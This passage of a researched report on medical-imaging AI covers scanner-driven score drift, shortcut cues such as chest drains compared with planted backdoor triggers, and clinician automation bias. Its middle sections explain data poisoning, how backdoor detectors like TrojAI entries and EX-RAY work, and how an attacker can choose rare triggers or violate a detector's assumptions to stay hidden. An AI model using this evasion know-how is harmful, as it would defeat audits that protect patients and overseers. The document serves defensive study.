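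The Grampian evaluation did not test these explanations against each other. A cleaner experiment would process the same raw images with both software versions and compare the scores. However, Mackenzie and colleagues point out that screening services rarely keep raw images for long.

### Further cases from 2026

The scores were too high in Grampian, but in Swiss breast screening they were too low on one type of machine. This is more dangerous because a model that flags few examinations can look accurate. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran ProFound AI, a commercial product, on 22,673 past mammography examinations from three types of machine. They first used the single threshold that worked best overall, a score of 23 out of 100, and then the best threshold for each type. The table counts cancers that doctors had found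 at screening.

| Machine | Median score | Women flagged, one threshold | Cancers flagged | Women flagged, own threshold | Cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 23.5% | 60 of 62 | 12.9% | 58 of 62 |
| GE | 8 | 22.7% | 18 of 20 | 17.2% | 18 of 20 |
| Philips | 3 | 5.0% | 21 of 33 | 8.4% | 25 of 33 |

If a clinic replaced a Siemens machine with a Philips one and kept the same threshold, it would see far fewer alarms, which it might welcome, but the model would miss about a third of the cancers. Lower prevalence does not explain the low scores, because the women imaged on the three machines were of similar age and doctors found slightly more cancers per woman on the Philips machines than on the Siemens ones.

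The product was licensed for all three machines, and the screening programme did not initially know about the difference. An executive at iCAD, which makes the product, told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. A shortage of Philips images in training is therefore a plausible cause, though the researchers could not confirm it. They also chose and tested the thresholds on the same patients, which probably makes the results in the last two columns look better than they would on new patients.

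*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a shift when researchers installed Google's mammography system at 12 London sites run by two screening services. The system ran silently, without influencing any decisions. The researchers had set its thresholds using images from around 2016. In the first weeks of use, from late 2023, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Resetting the thresholds lowered the system's rates to 6.7% and 10%. The AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images.

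Newer machines were probably part of the cause. On the older images, the same system recalled 10.9% of women X-rayed on the Selenia Dimensions, the machine used in Grampian, and 6.3% of those X-rayed on its predecessor. But the mix of patients had also changed, and the human readers had become more specific, which widened the gap between them and the AI. The study cannot separate the effects of these changes.

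Developers can reduce such problems by setting a threshold for each hospital before installation. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer did this using 10,000 cases from each of two English screening centres. However, a local threshold is reliable only while the local images stay the same.

Grampian later used Mia in live screening (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). Mia prompted an extra review of women whom the human readers had not recalled, which led to 11 more cancers being found among 10,889 women. Because of the earlier experience, the researchers paused all changes to the machines during the study. But the machines' software may have changed again before the study began, and Kheiron recommended recalibrating Mia. Time and governance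 constraints prevented this, so the team used thresholds derived from the older images. Mia recalled 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the first evaluation, a difference that could be natural variation.

### Why so few cases are public

Researchers have published very few field cases of this kind. The four described here all come from breast screening, and only the first Grampian evaluation followed an unchanged product through an update on the same machines. None documents harm to a patient, and the second Grampian study was the only one in which doctors saw the AI's output when making decisions.

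This is poor evidence that such failures are rare, because most hospitals are less likely than a screening programme to notice one. Screening programmes track how many women they recall, know roughly how many cancers to expect and follow up women who were not recalled. A hospital that uses AI on emergency X-rays may do none of this. Sconfienza (2026) argues in *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* that many institutions have no sustainable system for monitoring their AI, so a model can stay in use while its performance declines unnoticed. Even when staff do notice a problem, they may not report it. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that reporting rates for problems with medical devices are typically low. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) at the Mayo Clinic write in *State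 of the AI* that accounts from hospitals that do monitor their models are also scarce.

Software updates create frequent opportunities for failure. Mackenzie and colleagues followed 26 Hologic machines from 2011 to 2024 and found between two and six software versions in use at any one time. But many updates probably leave the images unchanged, and there is no public count of those that have altered an AI product's scores.

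## How far these failures resemble planted triggers

A pneumothorax model that relies on chest drains can look much like one that somebody has tampered with. Whether the resemblance goes further depends on what counts as a backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal definition precise enough to check against the medical cases.

### The definition, applied to drains and hospital markers

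An attacker starts with a clean training set S and may alter at most a share α of it, typically around 1%. The attacker picks the examples to alter, S_P, and applies a trigger function τ to them. This function changes each example in a systematic way, for instance by adding a red square to the image and changing the label to "dog". The altered examples, P = τ(S_P), replace the originals, and the rest of the training set, S_C, stays the same. If Perf(A → B) is the performance on images B of a model trained on A, the attack has two aims for a set S′ of new images:

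effectiveness: Perf(S_C ∪ P → τ(S′)) is large

imperceptibility: Perf(S_C ∪ P → S′) ≈ Perf(S → S′)

Because τ also changes the label, an attack is effective if the model gives the attacker's label to images with the trigger. It is imperceptible if the model does about as well on ordinary images as a model trained on the untouched data.

Nothing about a chest drain corresponds exactly to τ, because doctors put the drain in the patient, not in the image. Nobody falsifies the diagnosis either, so the nearest planted equivalent is a clean-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger to images that already have the target label and leaves the label unchanged. A hospital's marker is a little closer to τ because technicians add a fixed object to the image, but they add it for both healthy and diseased patients.

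Both cues are common in the data. Roughly a quarter of the Munich X-rays of patients lying on their backs showed a drain, judging by the drain rates among patients with and without a pneumothorax. In the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH images, 27% came from Mount Sinai.

To measure a cue's effectiveness, researchers have to add it to images that lack it. In the cleanest medical measurement, a network's accuracy on the same harmless moles fell from 84% to 46% when Winkler and colleagues marked the skin with ink. Khaddaj and colleagues planted triggers in models that sort small everyday photographs into ten classes. Accuracy on images with the trigger fell from about 87% to 42–76% in clean-label attacks and to 11–50% in attacks with false labels. Ink was therefore about as disruptive as a clean-label trigger, although a yes-or-no decision is easier to change than a choice among ten classes.

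A hospital marker has a weaker effect than the trigger an attacker usually wants, which would outweigh everything else in the image. Under the odds rule, the marker changes the decision only when the lung findings are neither very weak nor very strong, so a clear lung stays negative and an obvious pneumonia stays positive.

Medical shortcuts can seem to meet the imperceptibility condition on images from the training hospitals, but not when the ordinary images come from other hospitals, as Zech and colleagues' results at Indiana suggest.

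### Why a planted feature can look natural

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method can separate triggers from natural features without making assumptions. Their first premise, that a trigger is a feature, is true almost by definition. They define a feature as any function that returns 1 for some images and 0 for the rest, such as "contains cat ears". "Contains the red square" and "contains a chest drain" also fit this definition.

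The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that an investigator cannot tell from the data that a feature was planted without assuming something about how untampered data should look. Statisticians can often find tampered measurements when the genuine ones follow a known distribution, because the false ones stand out. Nobody has a comparable mathematical description of photographs, let alone of X-rays.

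In one experiment, the researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Each altered training picture was plausible and correctly labelled, so it is hard to say why a detector should flag it. In another experiment, a model trained on the unaltered ImageNet pictures would classify an image as "tennis ball" after they inserted a tennis ball. Earlier researchers had found that deer antlers have a similar effect in another image collection.

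Every backdoor detector therefore relies on an assumption, stated or not. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four kinds of assumption. The last column of this table applies each one to chest drains, and its entries are inferences rather than test results.

| Assumption | When it fails | Would it expose a drain shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the trigger form a separate group in the network's representation | The attacker designs the trigger to blend in | Perhaps, but other harmless objects could form groups too |
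| The trigger is small or has a certain form | The trigger is a large object, such as a hat | Perhaps, but not a hospital signature that covers most of the image |
| Training on images with the trigger does not help the model with clean images | The attacker leaves correct labels in place | Probably not, because the images show real patients with the disease |
| The features a model needs are each more common than the attacker's images | Important features are rare | No, because drains are too common |

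The argument is convincing for an investigator who has only the images and labels, but hospitals often have more information. They may know who collected the images and how, and any radiologist can explain that a drain is a treatment. Such knowledge is an assumption about the data in Khaddaj and colleagues' sense, but it is well founded, so the argument does not show that the task is hopeless in practice.

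The tennis ball is also a debatable example of an error, since the altered picture does contain a tennis ball. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that a correlation is spurious only in relation to a task. A drain is good evidence that a patient has had a pneumothorax, but poor evidence about who still needs treatment. The survey treats a planted trigger as a spurious correlation that somebody introduced on purpose. By its classification, the drain's correlation with disease already exists in the world, while the hospital marker's correlation can come from how developers assembled the data.

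### The strongest feature in the data

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one tied to the attack's own success, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the average output of the model on images with a given feature when exactly k training images have that feature. The output here is how strongly the model favours the recorded label. The feature's strength is the effect of one more such image:

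s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature in the same number of training images. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one.

The researchers tested this in eight experiments, training 100,000 models on random subsets of the data for each one. They used these models to estimate how much each training image affected the model's output on every other image, then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforced one another. They removed the most suspicious 10% of the images (20% in one experiment) and retrained. Accuracy on images with the trigger recovered to between 83% and 85% in all eight experiments, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by two or three percentage points.

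In one experiment, the assumption failed at first. The trigger was in 5% of the training images, and a random half of the data already contained so many of these images that adding one more made no difference. The measured strength was essentially zero, although the backdoor worked very well. The estimates separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of only 0.61. The AUC rose to 0.99 when the researchers used smaller subsets.

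Chest drains would probably cause the same difficulty. A network already trained on a thousand drains learns very little from the next one, so the drain's measured strength could be near zero even if the network depends on it heavily. Smaller subsets might solve this, but there is no fixed rule for choosing their size. Three other experiments with triggers in 5% of the images did not have this problem.

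Deleting the affected images also works less well as a remedy for incidental cues. A developer usually loses little of value by deleting poisoned images, but deleting every image with a drain would remove most of the pneumothorax cases in the NIH test data. A similar loss from the training data would leave the model far fewer examples of the disease to learn from.

### Natural trojans in the TrojAI programme

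If natural and planted triggers were very similar, backdoor detectors should raise false alarms on models that nobody has tampered with. TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, produced evidence on this. In each round, the organisers built a set of models, planted backdoors in some of them and asked competing teams to identify them. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), examines whether "natural trojans" could explain the false alarms.

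They first listed the clean models that at least half of the teams had misjudged, counting only each team's best detector. In nine of the first 12 rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models (121 of 1,490 across the nine rounds). In the other three, they made up 1% to 3%.

The misjudged models had often undergone more adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately distorted inputs to make it more robust. In one round, half of them came from one of the 11 datasets. But these patterns did not hold in every round, and many models with the same settings caused no false alarms. The detectors may simply have performed poorly on unfamiliar kinds of model. The researchers did not establish that any of the misjudged models contained a natural trojan.

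They also searched for triggers directly, using an optimisation program to design patches that would make clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers misread a sign. Patches of a given size and position worked about equally well on both kinds of model, except that small patches placed on the sign succeeded more than 80% of the time on some backdoored models, usually because the program had rediscovered the planted trigger. Without those cases, small patches did not reach that level on either kind of model. The organisers had designed the planted triggers to work almost every time.

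Reese and colleagues concluded that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack, and that natural weaknesses did not appear to have distorted the competition's results. This is reasonable evidence about optimised patches, but weaker evidence about shortcuts. A program had to design each patch pixel by pixel, and plain black or random patches usually worked much less well. Shortcuts such as chest drains need no such design and already appear in thousands of the model's training images.

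A third study came closer to the medical problem. Here the researchers defined a natural vulnerability as a feature of the input that changes the model's prediction when somebody alters it, although the correct answer stays the same. Their example is a model that associates football pitches with schools and therefore mistakes a military base with a pitch for a school. They measure the effect on errors like this:

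effect = E[M | do(Z = z), Y = y] − E[M | do(Z = z′), Y = y]

M is 1 if the model makes an error and 0 otherwise, Y is the true class, and Z is the feature, which somebody sets to z or z′. The invented pneumothorax model finds 90% of cases with a drain and 55% of those without, so removing the drain raises its error rate by 35 percentage points, provided the two groups of patients are otherwise alike.

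The TrojAI researchers found that a model's error rate for military facilities in satellite images differed significantly for pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning. They had tried many time windows and reported the most extreme result, and pictures taken at that hour may differ in other ways too. They did not test whether backdoor detectors flag models with such weaknesses, which would include shortcuts like the chest drain, and left that question for future work.

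The researchers prefer "natural vulnerabilities" to "natural trojans" because "trojan" implies that someone intended to manipulate the model. The report's executive summary still uses the older term and describes natural trojans as blurring the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one. The detailed results support the weaker claim that unplanted weaknesses exist and an adversary could sometimes exploit them.

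Other researchers consider natural triggers more dangerous. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 ordinary models from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, whereas existing scanners found at most 65. On one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the chosen wrong answer 94% of the time. These results may differ from TrojAI's partly because the traffic-sign models had some protection from adversarial training. The researchers also searched deliberately for these patches, so a high success rate does not mean that ordinary pictures would cause the same errors.

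Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a similar finding for models that analyse computer code. In *Securing Code Understanding*, natural triggers were weaker than planted ones, but inputs containing them were harder to separate from clean inputs in the model's representation. Most of the defences they tested did not work consistently against natural triggers. If the same is true of medical images, a hospital could not rely on a backdoor scanner to find shortcuts.

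### Separating natural from planted triggers

Some backdoor scanners are designed to dismiss natural triggers. They search for a small pattern that turns one class into another, and they can find one even in a clean model if two classes look alike. In one clean TrojAI model, two kinds of traffic sign were blue octagons that differed only in a small central symbol. The scanner found a trigger that resembled the second sign's symbol and wrongly reported a backdoor.

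*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to filter out these false alarms. The program first finds the smallest set of internal features that distinguishes the two classes by swapping feature values between their images until each image receives the other's label. It then repeats the procedure with images of the first class before and after the scanner adds the suspected trigger. If the two sets of features overlap substantially, the program treats the trigger as natural because it consists of features that already separate the classes.

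On one set of TrojAI models, the filter reduced false alarms from 218 to 19 among 552 clean models, but it also reduced the backdoored models found from 254 to 198, out of 276. Across the datasets, it removed 78% to 100% of false alarms, while the share of planted backdoors missed rose by up to 30%.

A chest drain would probably pass this filter. If a network has learned to recognize pneumothorax partly by the drain, then the drain is one of the features that distinguish the classes, and the program would classify it as natural. If every trigger the scanner finds is natural, the program reports the model as clean. That result would be correct about tampering, but it would falsely reassure a hospital about the model's performance on untreated patients, who have no drain.

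Liu and colleagues warn that a natural trigger between two dissimilar classes can be a sign of biased training data, and they suggest that developers publish information about natural triggers with their models. They also found planted backdoors easier to remove than natural ones.

### False triggers in colonoscopy images

Medical images can contain patterns similar to the simple triggers that researchers plant. Endoscopy images, for example, often have dark borders or text around the picture. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *StealthMark*, which uses a backdoor to prove who owns a model. They trained networks that outline organs or growths to respond to a planted pattern by changing their confidence slightly without changing the outline. A separate detector then looks for that change. They cite earlier studies that demonstrated harmful backdoors in several types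 of medical imaging model, including chest X-ray classifiers.

To find out how often ordinary images set off the detector, they ran it on colonoscopy images with nothing added. The table shows how often it reported each pattern.

| Network | Black edge | Noise | Text | Colour patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnUNet | 55.9% | 15.2% | 23.8% | 14.9% |
| Swin-UNet | 52.5% | 35.7% | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| SAM | 43.5% | 0% | under 1% | under 1% |

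These figures support the idea that ordinary image artefacts can act as triggers, but they probably overstate it. Even when the black-edge pattern was present, the detector's reported success rates on this collection were only 61%, 58% and 77% for the three networks, so some of the false detections were probably noise. The test also counted all clean images together, so it cannot show whether the errors were concentrated in images with dark borders. Half of the training images contained the planted pattern, a far larger share than an attacker would normally use.

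SAM, a large pretrained network, had almost no false detections for text or colour patches but many for black edges, which suggests that their resemblance to ordinary borders mattered.

The false detections also suggest a constraint on attackers. A planted trigger that resembles a common artefact will go off in routine use, and the errors may expose it. Yu and colleagues compared their method with conventional backdoors that deliberately spoil the outline. With a black edge as the trigger, nnUNet's overlap with the correct outline fell from 71% to 29% on colonoscopy images, but only from 92% to 90% on heart ultrasound. Half of the test images contained the trigger, so accidental activation does not account for all of the fall. Still, an attacker who wants to stay hidden has good reason to choose a pattern that is rare in ordinary images.

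### Where the likeness ends

The main differences come from who introduced the pattern and how common it is.

| | Planted trigger | Chest drain | Hospital marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | An attacker alters the training data | Doctors treat patients | Technicians label images, and developers pool hospitals |
| In ordinary images | Rare or absent | Common | Common at that hospital |
| Cost to accuracy | Little on ordinary images | More missed cases among untreated patients | Worse results at new hospitals |
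| Why tests miss it | The tester does not know the pattern | The average includes many treated patients | The test images come from the same hospitals |
| In routine test data | Usually not | Yes, with and without the disease | Yes, with the same link to the disease |

The largest practical difference is whether the cue appears in routine test data. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' radiologist could discover the drain problem by reviewing the model's errors, because the test set contained untreated patients. A similar review is unlikely to uncover a well-chosen trigger. If a pattern occurs by chance in one of every 100,000 images, a test set of 10,000 images has a 90% chance of containing no examples. Even if one did appear, the reviewer would see a single unexplained error. Hospital markers are an intermediate case, since the marker is visible in the test images but the errors may appear only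 at another hospital.

The medical cases are therefore useful evidence that a rule resembling a backdoor can survive ordinary testing outside the laboratory. Auditors can also use them to test their methods. A method meant to find whatever a model depends on should at least find a drain that appears in thousands of images, though this would not prove that it could also find a rare trigger. A specialised backdoor scanner may miss the drain by design, since EX-RAY's filter is designed to exclude features of this kind.

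Medical cases also cannot show how often people plant backdoors, or how well a detector would work against a determined attacker. An attacker who knows which assumption a detector relies on can choose a trigger that violates it, as Khaddaj and colleagues point out for detectors that look for separate groups of images. Chest drains and hospital markers do not change in response to an audit, so detecting them does not show that a method would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

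## Why clinicians working with the model may not notice

Hospitals usually rely on clinicians to catch mistakes made by the models they work with. To notice that an incidental cue is causing errors, a clinician needs an independent reading of the image, feedback on the true diagnosis, and enough similar cases to tell a pattern from an isolated error.

Noticing the problem can take more cases than one doctor sees. Suppose ten doctors share an emergency department that sees 50 untreated pneumothoraces a year. They use the invented model from earlier, which finds 55% of the cases without a drain, so it misses 22 or 23 of the 50. Based on its 83% sensitivity on the test set, the department would have expected 8 or 9 misses. Anyone who reviewed all 50 cases would see the problem, but each doctor sees only about five a year, of which the model misses about two instead of about one. A doctor won't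 see even that small difference if the patients go home undiagnosed and return the next day to a different doctor.

How much of this a clinician gets depends on how the hospital uses the software.

| Use of the AI | Independent reading | Feedback on the diagnosis | Enough similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown with the image | Only if the clinician decides before looking at the advice | If later tests or treatment reveal it | Rarely, for one clinician |
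| Second reader | Yes, if the human reads without seeing the AI's result | Soon for patients sent for tests, late for missed disease | Yes, if somebody pools the results |
| Triage | Yes, but possibly after a delay | From the radiologist's report | Yes, if somebody compares reports with scores |
| Autonomous reporting | No, for images the AI reports | Only if the patient gets worse or a doctor asks for a review | No |

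Clinicians have the best chance of noticing an AI's errors when it is used as a second reader. In breast screening, the human reader can record a decision before seeing the AI's result, and a third reader reviews any disagreements. But if the human and the AI both miss a cancer, nobody finds out until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening.

In triage, the software only sets the order of the queue, and a radiologist still reads every image. If the software puts an image showing a pneumothorax at the back, the radiologist may still find the pneumothorax, but hours late and without knowing why the software ranked the image so low.

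"Loss of oversight" here means that a hospital has lost at least one of four things: the skill to read images without AI, readings made independently of the model, feedback on the true diagnosis, or a person with the authority to stop the model.

### A model built to use the wrong cues

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues deliberately built shortcuts into AI models and tested whether clinicians would notice them. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) was a cause.

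Each clinician judged two patients without AI, three with scores from a standard model, and three with scores from a biased one. The trial's registration, which the website Syfrah reproduces, describes three biased models. One always gave a high score for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, and another always gave a high score for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more. The third gave a high score for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. Of the three cues, the filter is the closest to a scanner's signature. Each clinician saw only one kind of bias and did not know which type of model they were seeing.

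About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation whenever a score was above 50 out of 100. It was a heat map laid over the X-ray to show which regions had most affected the score.

| Help from the model | Diagnostic accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard scores | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard scores and heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
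| Biased scores | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased scores and heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The clinicians were willing to use the model's scores, which improved their accuracy slightly when the model was sound but reduced it much more when the model was biased. Accuracy on the affected diagnosis probably fell by more than 11.3 points, because the registered accuracy measure covers all three diagnoses and each biased model was biased for only one.

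The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have done nothing, even though they highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80, which has no bearing on pneumonia. A heat map marks a place on the image without giving a reason, so the clinician has to work out that the model was responding to bone and not to the lung behind it. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, so they had no reason to try.

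Heat maps may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

The Michigan experiment was a survey, so no patient's care depended on the answers, and three biased predictions are too few for anyone to recognise a pattern. Clinicians who used the same model for a year would have more chances to notice one. They would also be busier, and time pressure would probably make such errors worse, according to an editorial published with the study.

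### Deferring to a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram and believed it came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group.

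| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time. The gaps in the table overstate the harm because they compare good advice with bad advice, so part of each gap comes from good suggestions helping. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the system was simulated.

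Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, compared reading with and without AI, using commercial software from Lunit. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and read them again with it six weeks later. The cases included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The median reader found 71% of those cancers when working alone but only 39% with the AI. Eye tracking showed that readers also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often with the AI, at 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47.

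A missing cue could lead to the same situation. If a model gives an untreated pneumothorax a low score because there is no drain, the doctor sees no alert on the image and may search it less carefully.

Deference may not explain the whole fall in the Nottingham team's study, because the readers also did better on healthy women whom the software had wrongly flagged. Their specificity in these cases rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious when they worked alone. Only two did so with the AI, although it had placed three prompts on the images. The readers may have become less inclined to recall anyone in the second round, perhaps because the prompts came with low scores that reassured them. The study was also small, and the software was wrong on 28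 of the 60 cases, far more often than it would be in routine screening.

Still, the result fits with a study from Milan, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases.

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, advises radiologists to take the simple precaution of forming their own reading before they open the AI's output, and to write one line each time they disagree with it. After a year, those lines would show where the tool fails in their department. Pesapane also cites a study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists, so a hospital that hid the AI's results entirely would lose that benefit.

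### Whether unaided skill declines

An independent reading is less useful if the reader has become worse at working without AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the live video.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after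 (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the difference.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The patients from the waiting lists may also have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture. The two centres that started with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

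The examinations with AI are a further reason for doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without help a few months earlier. Their skill may have fallen by more than the software could make up, but a change in patients or workload would explain this just as well. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per examination was practically the same before and after (0.062 and 0.063).

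Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had practised for almost 28 years on average, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Those changes would be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but the effect on patients examined in the meantime would be the same.

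Later evidence is mixed. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, followed a single centre in Japan for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, reports that detection without AI did not decline. It improved among doctors who were already good at finding adenomas and stayed about the same among the others. The editorial also notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

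*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group examined without AI, along with more large adenomas. It suggests that the software may draw attention to tiny growths at the expense of dangerous ones. This would be a problem with using AI rather than a loss of skill. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on loss of skill inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither improvement nor decline.

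The Polish result is therefore a reason to measure unaided performance, but it is weak evidence that routine AI use makes doctors worse. It is even weaker evidence about radiologists, who search still images rather than live video.

### Reports that no radiologist reads

Autonomous reporting goes further than any of these arrangements, because the software decides that an X-ray is normal and issues the report itself. Nash and colleagues set out the arguments for and against doing this with chest X-rays in the UK.

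There is a serious case for letting software report X-rays autonomously. The UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, a shortfall that may reach 40% by 2028, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. That delay can harm a patient with lung cancer as surely as a wrong report can. If software could clear the normal X-rays, radiologists would reach the abnormal ones sooner. Because human readers also make mistakes, Nash and colleagues propose requiring autonomous software to be no worse than the standard for human reporting. Studies that chose thresholds for this purpose have found sensitivities above 99%, but with specificities between 28% and 67%. One Oxipit product already has European certification for autonomous reporting. UK law does not yet allow such reporting, because a human operator must sign each report.

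With cue failures, the main objection to having AI read X-rays without a radiologist is that hospitals would lose their discrepancy audits. In these audits, radiologists compare a colleague's report with a second reading of the same images, and there would be no colleague's report to compare.

Suppose 300 of every 1,000 chest X-rays are abnormal and the software has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 50%. It reports 353 X-rays as normal, 3 of them wrongly, and radiologists read the other 647. Then a new scanner lowers the sensitivity to 95%. The software now issues 15 wrong reports instead of 3, but the radiologists would see only that their list had shrunk from 647 to 635, which could happen on any quiet day. If the scanner had lowered the specificity instead, the extra false alarms would have been added to the radiologists' list, where they could notice them. Autonomous reporting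 therefore hides missed cases, which are the more dangerous kind of error.

In the workflow that Nash and colleagues propose, the treating doctor can still ask for a radiologist's review, and radiologists could read a random sample of the X-rays that the software labels normal. But a doctor is most likely to ask for a review when the patient's symptoms don't fit the report, so a report that misses a small tumour in a patient who feels well could easily go unquestioned.

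The radiologists' own judgement might also change. Nash and colleagues point out that regularly seeing normal X-rays helps radiologists stay confident in calling an image normal, and that trainees need them to learn what normal looks like. A radiologist who saw only the X-rays that the software had flagged might begin to see disease too readily. Nash and colleagues raise this as a concern but did not measure it. They suggest, among other remedies, mixing some normal X-rays back into the radiologists' lists.

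### Who can stop the model

A clinician who notices a failure may not have the authority to act on it beyond the patient in the room. Marcus Schabacker runs ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit that is helping the Food and Drug Administration develop ways to evaluate AI devices in use. In November 2026 he urged hospitals to decide "Who has the authority?" before they introduce a tool, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He also doubted the value of nominal human review. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray that AI has interpreted, but it won't learn from a quick glance how often reviewers catch serious errors.

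Health Data Management distinguishes three decisions that somebody must be responsible for: overriding a result at once, suspending the device across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again. A radiologist can override one patient's score after looking at the image, but suspending the device requires some sign that the error is not isolated, which one radiologist may not have. Restarting it requires testing it on enough local images to show that the problem is gone. In Grampian, that would have meant checking the new thresholds for each version of the mammography machines' software.

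Even a known problem can remain unsolved, as when the second Grampian study went ahead without the recalibration that Kheiron had recommended. *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that before launching a tool, health IT leaders at some hospitals now design a way to switch it off.

A hospital also needs enough staff to do the work if it turns the software off. In the autonomous reporting example, the radiologists would have to read 1,000 X-rays instead of 647, or 55% more. If the hospital had already cut its radiology staff to match the shorter list, whoever has the authority to stop the software would have to weigh the missed diagnoses against a new backlog.

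## Tests that expose reliance on a cue, and repairs

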